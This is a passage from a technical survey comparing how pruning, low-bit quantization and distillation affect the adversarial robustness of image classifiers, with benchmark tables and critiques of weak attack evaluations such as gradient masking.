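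The gains are much smaller where training from scratch worked. On CIFAR-10, pruned networks beat those trained from scratch by 0.4 to 3.6 points, except for the smallest LeNet, where training from scratch had collapsed to chance. Pruning the full ResNet-18 to $w = 1$ lowered its score from 49.31% to 37.99%, which kept only about a quarter of its advantage over the small network trained from scratch.

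Some of that gain may come from better training in general. For the smallest ResNet, clean accuracy rose by about 7 points, twice as much as robust accuracy did. Ye and colleagues doubled the training time of small networks whose loss was still falling, which makes the comparison fairer. But they chose checkpoints by test loss, and differences of half a point could easily change with another random seed.

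### Later tests of the same question

The HYDRA experiments found the same effect as Ye and colleagues, but larger. A VGG-16 trained from scratch at 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity reached 45.6%, 42.3% and 24.6% robust accuracy. HYDRA closed 62% to 67% of the gap between these networks and the dense one. Magnitude pruning, a cruder way to choose weights from a robust network, closed 30% to 35%, so it also did better than training from scratch.

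This isn't an exact replication, because the networks trained from scratch had scattered missing weights. A dense network with narrower layers and the same number of weights might have done better. HYDRA's networks also trained for 220 epochs in total, and Sehwag and colleagues don't mention training the others for longer.

*Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) repeated the comparison with several pruning methods and datasets. Again, pruned networks that inherited weights from a large robust network were more robust than networks with the same structure and random initial weights.

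*Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* reports that the lottery ticket hypothesis holds for adversarial training. The hypothesis is that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match it when trained alone from the same initial weights it had in the large network. Ye and colleagues had doubted that this holds for adversarial training, because most of their smallest networks still collapsed when they inherited initial weights from a larger one. Their test was weak evidence against the hypothesis, since those networks were small enough to collapse under most initialisations, and one of them reached 90.19% on MNIST with inherited weights.

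### Ten methods under one protocol

Piras and colleagues reviewed 26 robust pruning methods for their benchmark. Only 9 of the original papers had used AutoAttack, often on just a few networks. Three papers had used PGD with fewer than ten steps. Piras and colleagues used the 11 methods with working code to prune ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), then tested every network with AutoAttack at 8/255. They also removed HYDRA's extra training images.

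The table shows unstructured pruning of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. HARP extends HYDRA by also learning how much to prune each layer. FlyingBird keeps the network sparse throughout adversarial training, repeatedly deleting small weights and restoring others where the gradient is largest. LAMP sets each layer's sparsity with a formula that takes little compute.

| Method | Dense network | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
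|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingBird | – | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| ADMM (Ye and colleagues) | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | – | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |
| Magnitude pruning | – | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |

FlyingBird and HARP held up best, and Piras and colleagues think this is because both adjust the sparsity of each layer. Pruning every layer equally can leave small layers with too few weights. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the first layer has 1,728 weights feeding 64 filters, so deleting 99% of every layer leaves only 17 weights there and most of the filters empty. The largest layers have more than two million weights each and still keep over 20,000. LAMP alone raised magnitude pruning by about 7 points at 99% sparsity, to within 2 points of HYDRA. A simple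 formula can therefore provide part of the apparent advantage of learned scores.

FlyingBird's result also narrows the conclusion from Ye and colleagues, because it was the most robust method at 90% and 95% sparsity without ever training the full network. Only a small share of its connections is active at once, but the active connections change during training, so the method can try many of them. These changes may provide much of the benefit that Ye and colleagues attributed to starting with a large network.

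Structured pruning, which deletes whole filters, was usually worse than unstructured pruning. At 90% sparsity, HARP fell from 45.40% with unstructured pruning to 41.59% with structured pruning, and ADMM fell from 43.68% to 37.30%. TwinRep, which represents each weight as a product of two numbers during training, was an exception. It scored 44.30% with structured pruning and 42.93% with unstructured pruning.

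### What happened to the earlier figures

The benchmark's AutoAttack scores were 1.7 to 6.4 points below the PGD scores in the original papers. FlyingBird fell from 50.97% to 46.49% at 90% sparsity, and TwinRep from 49.30% to 42.93%. Dense networks also score lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, by 3.6 points for the VGG-16 in the HYDRA experiments, so much of the drop comes from the change of attack rather than from pruning. Retraining the networks may account for some of the rest.

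An earlier re-test separates the two more clearly because it compares different levels of sparsity under each attack. In *Samples on Thin Ice*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023) used a strengthened AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to test twelve networks pruned with HYDRA, ADMM or ATMC, which combines pruning with quantization.

| Method and network | Reported, 90% sparse | Reported, 95% sparse | AutoAttack, 90% sparse | AutoAttack, 95% sparse |
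|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA, WideResNet-28-4 | 55.20% | 54.20% | 52.80% | 50.90% |
| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 49.50% | 48.70% | 46.70% | 45.10% |
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 43.37% | 44.17% | 44.07% | 43.00% |
| ADMM, VGG-16 | 43.56% | 43.96% | 40.50% | 38.20% |
| ATMC, ResNet-34 | 43.78% | 43.24% | 38.20% | 36.30% |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 41.83% | 42.75% | 36.90% | 35.70% |

When sparsity goes from 90% to 95%, the reported accuracy rises in three of the six rows, but accuracy under AutoAttack falls in all six. With 1,000 images, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so no single fall is conclusive. However, the consistent direction suggests that heavier pruning reduces robustness more than the original tests showed.

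Piras and colleagues also examined which clean images a network misclassifies only after pruning. For each test image, they estimated the smallest perturbation that fooled the dense network, which measures the image's distance from the decision boundary. When a random image that the network misclassified only after pruning was compared with a random image it still classified correctly, the misclassified one was closer to the boundary 89% to 96% of the time. They suggest giving such images more weight in training. The pattern is unsurprising, since a slight shift of the boundary affects the nearest images first, but it shows that pruning mostly makes small changes to the boundary instead of causing errors on images far from it.

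### Results since 2025

HYDRA and HARP keep only the highest-scoring weights, so a tiny change in the scores can change which weights survive. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, made this choice more stable. Before each update, their method finds a small change to the scores that raises the robust loss, and then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss at that point. It takes about 15% more time during the pruning stage. These are its AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 when added to HARP:

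| Sparsity | ResNet-18, HARP | ResNet-18, with S2AP | WideResNet-28-4, HARP | WideResNet-28-4, with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 49.36% | – | 50.12% | – |
| 80% | 48.86% | 50.10% | 50.08% | 51.28% |
| 90% | 49.47% | 50.34% | 50.52% | 51.83% |
| 95% | 48.29% | 49.50% | 50.57% | 51.04% |
| 99% | 42.24% | 42.98% | 44.68% | 44.93% |

At 95% sparsity, the WideResNet-28-4 has about 306,000 weights left and is as robust as the dense network. Several pruned networks score higher than the dense ones, but they also had more training. S2AP's final training stage also perturbs the weights, which is known to improve robustness, and Piras and colleagues don't report doing this for the dense networks. Before that stage, S2AP changed HARP's ResNet-18 results by between −0.6 and +0.9 points, which is within the variation between runs, so most of the improvement probably comes from the final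 training.

The HARP paper's own scores are harder to reconcile with the benchmark's. For a ResNet-18 pruned with HARP to 90% sparsity, the paper reports 49.47% accuracy under AutoAttack and the benchmark reports 45.40%, although their dense networks differed by only 0.1 points. At 99% sparsity, the paper's score is the lower one, at 42.24% compared with 45.50% in the benchmark. Different training settings are the likely cause. Until the cause is known, a difference of two or three points between pruning methods means little, and it remains uncertain whether pruning 90% of the weights lowers accuracy under attack by about 4 points or not at all.

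Structured pruning also did better than in the benchmark. A ResNet-18 pruned with HARP had 49.60% robust accuracy with a quarter of its operations and still had 48.28% with a fifteenth. HYDRA matched HARP at a quarter but fell to 38.69% at a fifteenth, probably because it has to prune every layer equally.

The losses are much larger on ImageNet. A dense ResNet-50 scored 36.82%. Pruning it with HARP lowered the score to 33.01% at 80% sparsity, 24.05% at 90% and 12.92% at 99%, and S2AP added between 1 and 3 points to each. The benchmark's figure for HARP at 90% is similar, at 23.35%. A network of this size may need most of its weights for a task with a thousand classes. The retraining was also shorter and used a form of adversarial training that took less compute, so some of the loss may be avoidable.

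S2AP also includes what Piras and colleagues believe is the first robust pruning of a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With HYDRA, the transformer scored 26.45% on CIFAR-10 at 20% sparsity and 24.71% at 50%. They don't report a score for the unpruned network, so the total drop in score from pruning is unknown.

*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) compares a newer method with HYDRA and a variant of FlyingBird, but its tests use a PGD attack that limits the L2 norm of the perturbation, so its scores can't be compared with those above.

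### Whether sparsity itself makes a network robust

Some researchers make the stronger claim that deleting weights increases robustness. One argument is that fewer connections can lower a network's Lipschitz constant. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* cites a 2018 proof that suitably higher sparsity makes ordinarily trained networks more robust. But *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) notes that robustness falls steeply at high sparsity, and Ye and colleagues note that sparse networks are still easy to attack without adversarial training.

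Some of the evidence that pruning improves robustness comes from tests with weak attacks. *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that pruning improved robustness without adversarial training, but measured it with FGSM, a single-step attack. Such tests are potentially unreliable, according to the benchmark paper.

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (August 2026) makes a similar claim, describing an 80% sparse network as "substantially more robust" than a dense one. The test images came from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Under FGSM at 2/255, the sparse network scored 88.4% and the dense one 80.5%. The paper also used PGD, but not AutoAttack. The two networks differ in training method as well as sparsity, so the comparison can't show that sparsity caused the difference.

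Other gains don't depend on the strength of an attack. Using one method of certified training, Sehwag and colleagues proved that a dense CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of at least 45.5%, and at least 46.1% after they deleted 90% of its weights. Pruning may have reduced overfitting or made the network easier to certify. However, the perturbation budget was only 2/255, and the gain was less than a percentage point.

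The strongest claim is that a randomly initialised network already contains a subnetwork more robust than the dense network, even without training the weights. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) lists this among earlier findings. In the benchmark, a 90% sparse ResNet-18 found this way scored 14.31%, though Piras and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original results, falling about 15 points short. In their later S2AP experiments, they reached 34.42% with the same method, still 15 points below an adversarially trained dense network.

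Sehwag and colleagues started with a VGG-16 that was trained only on clean images and had 0% robust accuracy. They deleted half of its weights, left the others unchanged, and got a subnetwork with 43.5% accuracy under PGD. They found this subnetwork by searching with the robust loss, so attacked images still guided the choice of every weight. When they chose which half to keep by clean accuracy instead, the subnetwork was 95.0% accurate on clean images.

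## Adversarial training at low numerical precision

On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks seem to keep nearly all their robust accuracy when quantized down to 4 bits, and they lose 5 to 8 points when each weight has a single bit. Results at 2 and 3 bits conflict. Rounding can also block an attack without making the network harder to fool.

### Rounding weights and activations

With $b$ bits, a number can take only $2^b$ different values, so the network has to round. For a value $x$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a common rule is

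$$Q_b(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^b-1)\,x\big)}{2^b-1},$$

which spaces the levels evenly. Eight bits give 256 levels, four bits give 16, and two bits give only 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Networks with one-bit weights usually use the values −1 and +1.

Many quantized networks round both their weights and their activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. An attack on the image changes the activations but not the weights, so rounding the activations affects robustness more directly than rounding the weights does.

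Post-training quantization rounds a trained network, which takes little compute, but the network can't adapt to the rounding errors. Quantization-aware training rounds the network during training, so the weights can adjust. However, rounding is a staircase function that is flat between steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and training gets no gradient.

The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, write as

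$$y = x + \mathrm{stop}\big(Q_b(x) - x\big).$$

The function "stop" returns its input unchanged but counts as a constant when the computer takes derivatives. The output $y$ therefore equals the rounded value, but its derivative with respect to $x$ is 1, as if there were no rounding. Training also keeps a full-precision copy of the weights. A single update is usually too small to move a weight to the next level, but many small updates add up in the copy.

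### Quantization-aware adversarial training

Adversarial training combines with this directly. If $Q_b(\theta)$ stands for the network with its weights and activations rounded, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(Q_b(\theta),\, x+\delta,\, y\big)\Big].$$

Training goes as follows:

1. Start from a full-precision network, preferably one that has already had adversarial training.
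2. Round the weights and activations, and attack the rounded network with several steps of PGD. The straight-through estimator supplies the gradients with respect to the pixels.
3. Compute the rounded network's loss on the attacked images, and apply the resulting update to the full-precision copy of the weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every batch. At the end, keep only the rounded weights.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) made the most systematic comparison of bit widths in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*. They quantized the weights and activations of a small network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10. They trained networks for 60 more epochs when starting from trained weights, and for 200 epochs when starting from random weights. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

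| Starting network | When the rounding happens | 32 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | after training | 46.43% | 46.58% | 47.74% | 47.84% |
| Adversarially trained | during adversarial training | 46.34% | 47.36% | 47.57% | 48.48% |
| Random weights | during adversarial training | 46.83% | 46.79% | 46.48% | 45.83% |
| Trained on clean images | during adversarial training | 41.25% | 36.89% | 37.14% | 50.29% |
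| Adversarially trained | during training on clean images | 0.00% | 0.03% | 0.13% | 0.10% |

In the first three rows, going from 32 to 4 bits changes robust accuracy by between −1.0 and +2.1 points. Li and colleagues write that rounding a finished robust network to fewer bits makes it less robust, but their robustness figures rise slightly. Clean accuracy falls by about 1 point in the first two rows and 4 in the third. At 2 bits, training did not converge in any of the five settings.

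The last row matters most for deployment. Quantization-aware training normally uses clean images, and here it removed all of the starting network's robustness, even at 32 bits. A developer who applies a standard quantization-aware recipe to a robust network would see clean accuracy rise from 77% to about 90% and might not notice the lost robustness.

The 50.29% in the fourth row is hard to believe. That network has the lowest clean accuracy in the table (64.95%), yet under attack it scores 13 points higher than its 6-bit version. A weakness in the attack could explain the jump, and testing with PGD alone can't rule that out.

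Li and colleagues also trained quantized students to match a robust full-precision teacher, without generating attacks. Students that started from the robust weights scored 48.2% at 8 bits and 45.1% at 4 bits. Students that started from random weights did worse throughout, with scores falling from 40.7% at 32 bits to 34.6% at 4 bits and 29.9% at 3 bits.

### Absorbing and amplifying a perturbation

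Rounding can remove a small perturbation or enlarge it, depending on where the value lies. For example, when an activation is rounded to 2 bits, the boundary between the levels 1/3 and 2/3 is at 0.5. If an attack moves the activation from 0.40 to 0.45, both values round to 1/3 and the perturbation disappears. If it moves the activation from 0.48 to 0.53, the rounded value jumps from 1/3 to 2/3, so a change of 0.05 becomes a change of 0.33. At 8 bits the levels are only 1/255 apart, so both effects are tiny.

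Lin and colleagues measured which effect dominates. They attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images and computed the relative change in the activations after the first layer of a wide ResNet,

$$D(A, A') = \frac{\|A - A'\|_2}{\|A\|_2},$$

where $A$ comes from the clean image and $A'$ from the attacked one. Rounding to 3 bits reduced this distance when the perturbation was small and increased it when the perturbation exceeded about 3/255. Later layers make matters worse, because each can enlarge the perturbation it receives. In a VGG-16, the distance grew from layer to layer, and it grew faster with fewer bits. A perturbation that is small in the image can therefore be large by the time it reaches the deeper layers, where rounding amplifies it further.

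The growth has a limit, since a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Sixteen layers that each enlarge a perturbation by 20% enlarge it 18-fold in total. Defensive quantization tries to keep each layer's constant near 1 by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \big\|W_l^{\top}W_l - I\big\|^2.$$

Here $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the penalty is zero, the layer preserves the length of every input. The penalty keeps perturbations smaller so that fewer activations cross a rounding boundary, but rounding can still make an activation jump by a whole level.

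Lin and colleagues tested this on a WideResNet-28-10 with rounded activations and no adversarial training. These are its accuracies under FGSM, the single-step attack, at 8/255:

| Training | 32 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.3% | 30.2% | 19.0% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| With the penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) | 49.1% | 51.8% | 49.8% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% |

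Without the penalty, the 5-bit network loses 9 points of accuracy under attack but none on clean images, so a test on clean images alone would miss the loss. Bit width makes little difference when the penalty is used.

Most of this robustness disappears under PGD, a stronger attack. At the same budget, a 1-bit network with the penalty scored 4%, compared with 1% for an ordinary full-precision network. The method looks more useful when combined with adversarial training, where it raised PGD accuracy from 44% to 50%. The penalty may account for most of that gain, since it added almost 10 points under FGSM to a network without rounding.

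Li and colleagues found the opposite trend at a very small budget. Under PGD at 1/255, rounding the activations of an ordinary ResNet-20 from 32 bits to 2 raised its accuracy by 33 points, while rounding its weights added only 7. At 8/255, ordinary networks of every bit width scored about zero. Both results fit the idea that rounding absorbs small perturbations and amplifies large ones. However, rounding can also raise the measured accuracy by weakening the attack without making the network more robust.

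### When rounding blocks the attack

PGD needs a gradient, which low precision can degrade in several ways. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, ran five attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that had no adversarial training. The table shows accuracy under four of these attacks when both weights and activations are rounded.

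| Attack | Uses gradients | 32 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM (PGD without the random start) | yes | 7% | 6% | 66% |
| Carlini–Wagner | yes | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| SPSA | no | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| ZOO | no | 0% | 73% | 56% |

SPSA reduces the 1-bit network's accuracy to 16% without access to gradients, using the same perturbation budget as BIM. Under BIM alone, the network appears more robust than the best adversarially trained ResNet-18s. The Carlini–Wagner result is weaker evidence against the network's robustness, because that attack has no fixed budget and its successful perturbations changed some pixels by more than twice the amount allowed to BIM and SPSA.

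Attacks that don't use gradients can also fail. ZOO estimates the slope of the loss by changing one pixel very slightly. That change usually leaves every rounded activation unchanged, which gives a slope of zero, but it occasionally pushes one across a rounding boundary, which gives a very large slope. Neither estimate helps the attack choose a direction. SPSA also estimates slopes from small changes, but its method suits functions with sudden jumps. A tester who tried only BIM and ZOO would conclude that the 1-bit network was robust.

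Bernhard and colleagues saw no gradient masking when they rounded only the weights, even to 1 bit. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) reported it in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*. Their ResNet-18 with 1-bit weights, trained on clean images, had 27% accuracy under PGD and still had 18% when PGD used 20 random starts. The corresponding figures for a VGG-16 were 47% and 38%. The results may differ because Bernhard and colleagues left the first and last layers at full precision, while Gupta and Ajanthan rounded every layer. Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking, however, in 1-bit ImageNet networks, which usually keep those two layers at full precision.

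They traced the problem to the confidence of binary networks, which makes the gradient round to zero. Croce and Hein described this same weakness in plain PGD. Multiplying the raw scores by a suitable number $\beta$ before computing the loss makes the gradient usable again. With this change alone, PGD reduced the accuracy of all five 1-bit architectures they tested on CIFAR-10 to zero.

Adversarial training doesn't prevent gradient masking. Lin and colleagues trained three ResNet-18s adversarially, two of them with 2-bit activations. They attacked each network both directly and with images made to fool a separate VGG-16.

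| Activations | Clean accuracy | Direct attack | Attack made for another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2 bits, Tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2 bits, ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

Tanh and ReLU6 limit the range of the activations before rounding. The Tanh network's apparent 20-point gain from quantization is doubtful, because attacks borrowed from another network worked better than attacks made with access to the network itself, which should be at least as effective. The ReLU6 results show no such reversal, so that network's small loss is more believable.

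In *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, Song, Fallon and Li (2020) deliberately used gradient masking by passing the weights of the last layers through a nonlinear function. A 3-bit CIFAR-10 network then scored 86.9% under PGD but only 23.1% under Carlini–Wagner. Other papers give too little information to tell whether masking explains their robustness. For example, the abstract of *Robustness-aware 2-bit quantization with real-time performance for neural network* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) bases its claim of robustness on FGSM alone.

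### Attacks made for a different bit width

When a phone runs a quantized network, an attacker may have only the public full-precision version. Bernhard and colleagues found that FGSM, BIM and SPSA attacks transfer poorly between versions with different bit widths. The versions' gradients were nearly perpendicular, so a perturbation built for one version moved the input in a direction that barely mattered to another. Rounding can also block transfer by mapping the clean and attacked values to the same level.

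This gives limited protection because the attacker can quantize a substitute network. In *Quantization Aware Attack*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that attacks transfer much better to networks of other architectures when the substitute uses very few bits, and better still when it is trained at several bit widths at once. Bernhard and colleagues also tested a defence that accepts a prediction only when most of five networks with different bit widths agree on it, but they concede that it is useless against an attacker who knows the details of the deployed system.

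Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly addresses related problems. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes an earlier finding that 8-bit networks on small devices resist some attacks better than full-precision ones, but objects that this was tested only with attacks designed for ordinary networks. *Stabilizing Quantization-Aware Training by Implicit-Regularization on Hessian Matrix* (2025) adds adversarial perturbations to a network's internal features, but does so to make quantized training more stable. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) trains quantized networks against adversarial patches, which cover a small area of the image with a conspicuous pattern and so fall outside the pixel budget. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024) report in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* that such patches still work at 2 bits.

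### Whether robust networks are harder to quantize

Song, Fallon and Li concluded that adversarial training and quantization work badly together. They rounded the weights of trained networks to 3 bits with evenly spaced levels and did not quantize the activations. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell from 99.2% to 99.0% for an ordinary network and from 98.4% to 42.7% for an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 95.0% to 47.9% for an ordinary network and from 87.3% to 19.8% for an adversarially trained one.

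They explain this by splitting the error in one layer's output into its sources. If rounding changes the weights $W$ by $\Delta W$ and the attack changes the layer's input $x$ by $\Delta x$, the error is

$$(W+\Delta W)(x+\Delta x) - Wx = W\Delta x + \Delta W x + \Delta W\Delta x.$$

The first term comes from the attack, the second comes from rounding, and the third is small. The second term is large if $\Delta W$ has a large Lipschitz constant. In the last layer of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this constant was above 2, higher than in the other networks compared.

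The robust CIFAR-10 network's PGD accuracy fell from 66.8% to 17.9%, almost entirely because its clean accuracy collapsed. The quantized network classified few clean images correctly, but it still got most of those right under attack. The experiment therefore shows that crude 3-bit rounding breaks classifiers, especially robust ones, but it gives little evidence about whether a working low-precision network can be robust.

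*Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (Song, Ranjan and Li, 2021), a follow-up with two of the same authors, came close to reversing the result by choosing each layer's precision separately. The method starts every layer at 1 bit and adds bits until the Lipschitz constants of the rounded weights and of the rounding error are both low enough. It tries both evenly spaced levels and logarithmic ones, which are closer together near zero, and keeps whichever gives the smaller error. For the 32-layer CIFAR-10 network, it chose logarithmic levels throughout, with 2 bits in nine layers, 3 bits in twenty and 4 bits in three.

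This network scored 48.6% under PGD, compared with 46.8% at full precision, 17.7% with evenly spaced 3-bit levels and 28.5% with logarithmic 3-bit levels in every layer. The first two figures overstate the recovery, because clean accuracy fell from 87.3% to 81.8% and accuracy under PGD attacks built without access to the weights fell from 80.6% to 75.7%. Direct attacks may therefore have become slightly less effective against the quantized network.

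Li and colleagues rounded a finished robust network to 4 bits without loss, probably because their method puts more quantization levels where most of the values lie. Song, Fallon and Li report that adding quantization-aware training made their adversarially trained networks worse, but they give no figures, and the experiments of Li and colleagues and of Gupta and Ajanthan suggest the opposite.

### The bit width at which robustness falls

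The next table compares adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with their full-precision versions. The first five rows use PGD, and the last uses whichever of several attacks was strongest against each network. The range in the last row covers three ways of training 1-bit weights.

| Precision | Network | Rounding | Full precision | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, weights and activations | ResNet-20 | during training | 46.3% | 47.4% |
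| 4 bits, weights and activations | ResNet-20 | during training | 46.3% | 48.5% |
| 3 bits, weights, evenly spaced | 32-layer wide ResNet | after training | 46.8% | 17.7% |
| 2 to 4 bits, weights, chosen by layer | 32-layer wide ResNet | after training | 46.8% | 48.6% |
| 2 bits, activations | ResNet-18 | during training | 50.5% | 48.9% |
| 1 bit, weights | ResNet-18 | during training | 47.2% | 39.3–42.1% |

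Robustness begins to fall somewhere below 4 bits, and how soon depends on the rounding method. The 1-bit result is the firmest, because Gupta and Ajanthan used their corrected version of PGD and two of AutoAttack's four components gave similar results. Accuracy under AutoAttack's improved PGD was 49.0% for the full-precision network and 40.9% for a 1-bit one, and under Square Attack it was 54.1% and 46.7%. The robust 1-bit networks' accuracy was only 1 to 2 points lower under the corrected attack than under plain PGD, so adversarial training had left little gradient masking to undo. A loss of 5 to 8 points is modest for a network whose weights take up a thirty-second of the space, but its activations were still at full precision.

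The evidence that 8-bit and 4-bit precision are harmless is weaker. It comes from one small network attacked with PGD, and Li and colleagues used AutoAttack only on networks without adversarial training. The conclusion is still plausible for 8 bits, because the levels are so close together that rounding changes little. At 4 bits, it is quite possible that PGD missed a loss of a few points, since the differences between PGD and AutoAttack in earlier sections were often larger than that.

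The 2-bit figure is the least certain. The quantized ResNet-18 lost 1.6 points under direct attack but 6.1 points under attacks made for another network. Its weights also kept their full precision, and when Li and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 2 bits, adversarial training didn't converge.

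## Distillation, pruning and quantization at equal cost

Rounding a robust network to 8 bits or deleting 90% of its weights can leave its robust accuracy almost unchanged. Quantization saves storage, distillation into a small network saves storage and operations, and the savings from pruning depend on which weights it deletes. Researchers have mostly studied the three methods separately, so published experiments don't yet show which one keeps the most robustness for the same storage and computation.

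Distillation studies usually start with a WideResNet-34-10 or a stronger public network and report the student's parameter count. Pruning studies tend to start with a ResNet-18, a VGG-16 or a WideResNet-28-4 and report the share of weights deleted. Quantization studies report the number of bits per weight, often for even smaller networks. Distillation studies commonly test robustness with AutoAttack, but most pruning and quantization papers used PGD or a weaker attack.

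*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviewed pruning and quantization together and found contradictory results. Two pruning studies reported better robustness without adversarial training, but neither used PGD. The effect of pruning also depended on whether the baseline was the original large network or a small one trained from scratch.

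### Three ways to compress a WideResNet-34-10

The WideResNet-34-10 has 46.2 million parameters, which take up 185 MB at 32 bits. Deleting 95% of them leaves 2.3 million, as many as MobileNetV2 has. The remaining values take 9.2 MB, but the file must also record their positions. A map with one bit for every original weight adds 5.8 MB. If the positions are random, even the most compact code needs

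$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per original weight, where $p$ is the share of weights kept. For $p = 0.05$ this is 0.29 bits, or 1.7 MB in total. The pruned network therefore takes 11 to 15 MB, compared with 9 MB for MobileNetV2.

Ordinary hardware still multiplies by the weights that pruning set to zero, so the pruned network still needs 13.3 billion multiply-adds per image. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) notes that deleting individual weights also makes memory access irregular. Hardware that skipped every zero would need about 670 million multiply-adds, assuming every layer lost the same share of weights. That is still 3.6 times as many as MobileNetV2 needs, because the WideResNet uses each weight about 290 times per image and MobileNetV2 about 80 times.

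At 8 bits, the WideResNet takes 46 MB, about as much as a 32-bit ResNet-18. It still performs 13.3 billion multiply-adds, 12 times as many as the ResNet-18. Quantization alone would have to store each weight in 1.6 bits to match MobileNetV2's 9 MB.

A distilled MobileNetV2 performs 187 million multiply-adds, 1.4% as many as the WideResNet. This count is the same on any hardware, but running time may not fall by the same factor. Goldblum and colleagues counted multiply-adds because running time depends on the implementation and the software.

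None of the pruning and quantization studies above used a WideResNet-34-10, so the next table gives the costs for that network beside robust accuracies from the closest available experiments. An asterisk marks results under PGD instead of AutoAttack.

| Method | Storage | Multiply-adds | Network tested | Robust accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation into ResNet-18 | 45 MB | 1.1 billion | WideResNet-34-10 teacher | 53.08% → 51.49% |
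| Distillation into MobileNetV2 | 9 MB | 187 million | WideResNet-34-10 teacher | 53.08% → 50.17% |
| Pruning 95% of weights, HARP | 11–15 MB | 0.67–13.3 billion | WideResNet-28-4 | 50.12% → 50.57% |
| Pruning 95% of weights, HYDRA | 11–15 MB | 0.67–13.3 billion | WideResNet-28-4 | 57.2% → 54.2%* |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 46 MB | 13.3 billion | ResNet-20 | 46.3% → 47.4%* |

Pruning might do even better on the WideResNet-34-10, because larger networks seem to have more redundant weights. When Sehwag and colleagues deleted 90% of the weights with HYDRA, a WideResNet-28-10 lost 0.3 points under PGD, while the WideResNet-28-4 lost 2.0.

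### Limits on storage and limits on operations

If storage is the only limit, 8-bit quantization is a sensible first step. It also works on a distilled student, reducing a ResNet-18 to 11 MB and a MobileNetV2 to 2.3 MB. If the large network has to fit into less than 46 MB, the natural next step is to delete individual weights. The positions of the remaining weights then take up a larger share of the file, because the values themselves are stored at only 8 bits. A WideResNet-34-10 with 95% of its weights deleted and the rest at 8 bits has 2.3 MB of values and between 1.7 and 5.8 MB of positions.

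Distillation and structured pruning, which deletes whole filters, are the better choices when operations or latency are limited. A ResNet-18 pruned with HARP to a fifteenth of its operations scored 48.28%. By Goldblum and colleagues' count, it would use about 73 million multiply-adds, fewer than half as many as the distilled MobileNetV2, which scored 50.17%.

Structured pruning is less dependable. In the benchmark of Piras and colleagues, HARP scored 41.59% at 90% structured sparsity. Sehwag and colleagues got worse results with HYDRA on a VGG-16. Its PGD accuracy fell from about 51% to 38.0% when they deleted half of the filters and to 16.7% when they deleted 90%.

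### Direct comparisons

Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, compared all three methods on ResNets without adversarial training. They used Office-31, a small set of photographs of office objects, and attacked fewer than 300 test images. They compressed a ResNet-50 into two networks with 11.2 million parameters each, one by pruning filters and the other by distillation into a ResNet-18. Averaged over seven strong attacks, the distilled network scored 65.94%, the pruned one 16.83%, and an ordinary ResNet-18 22.27%.

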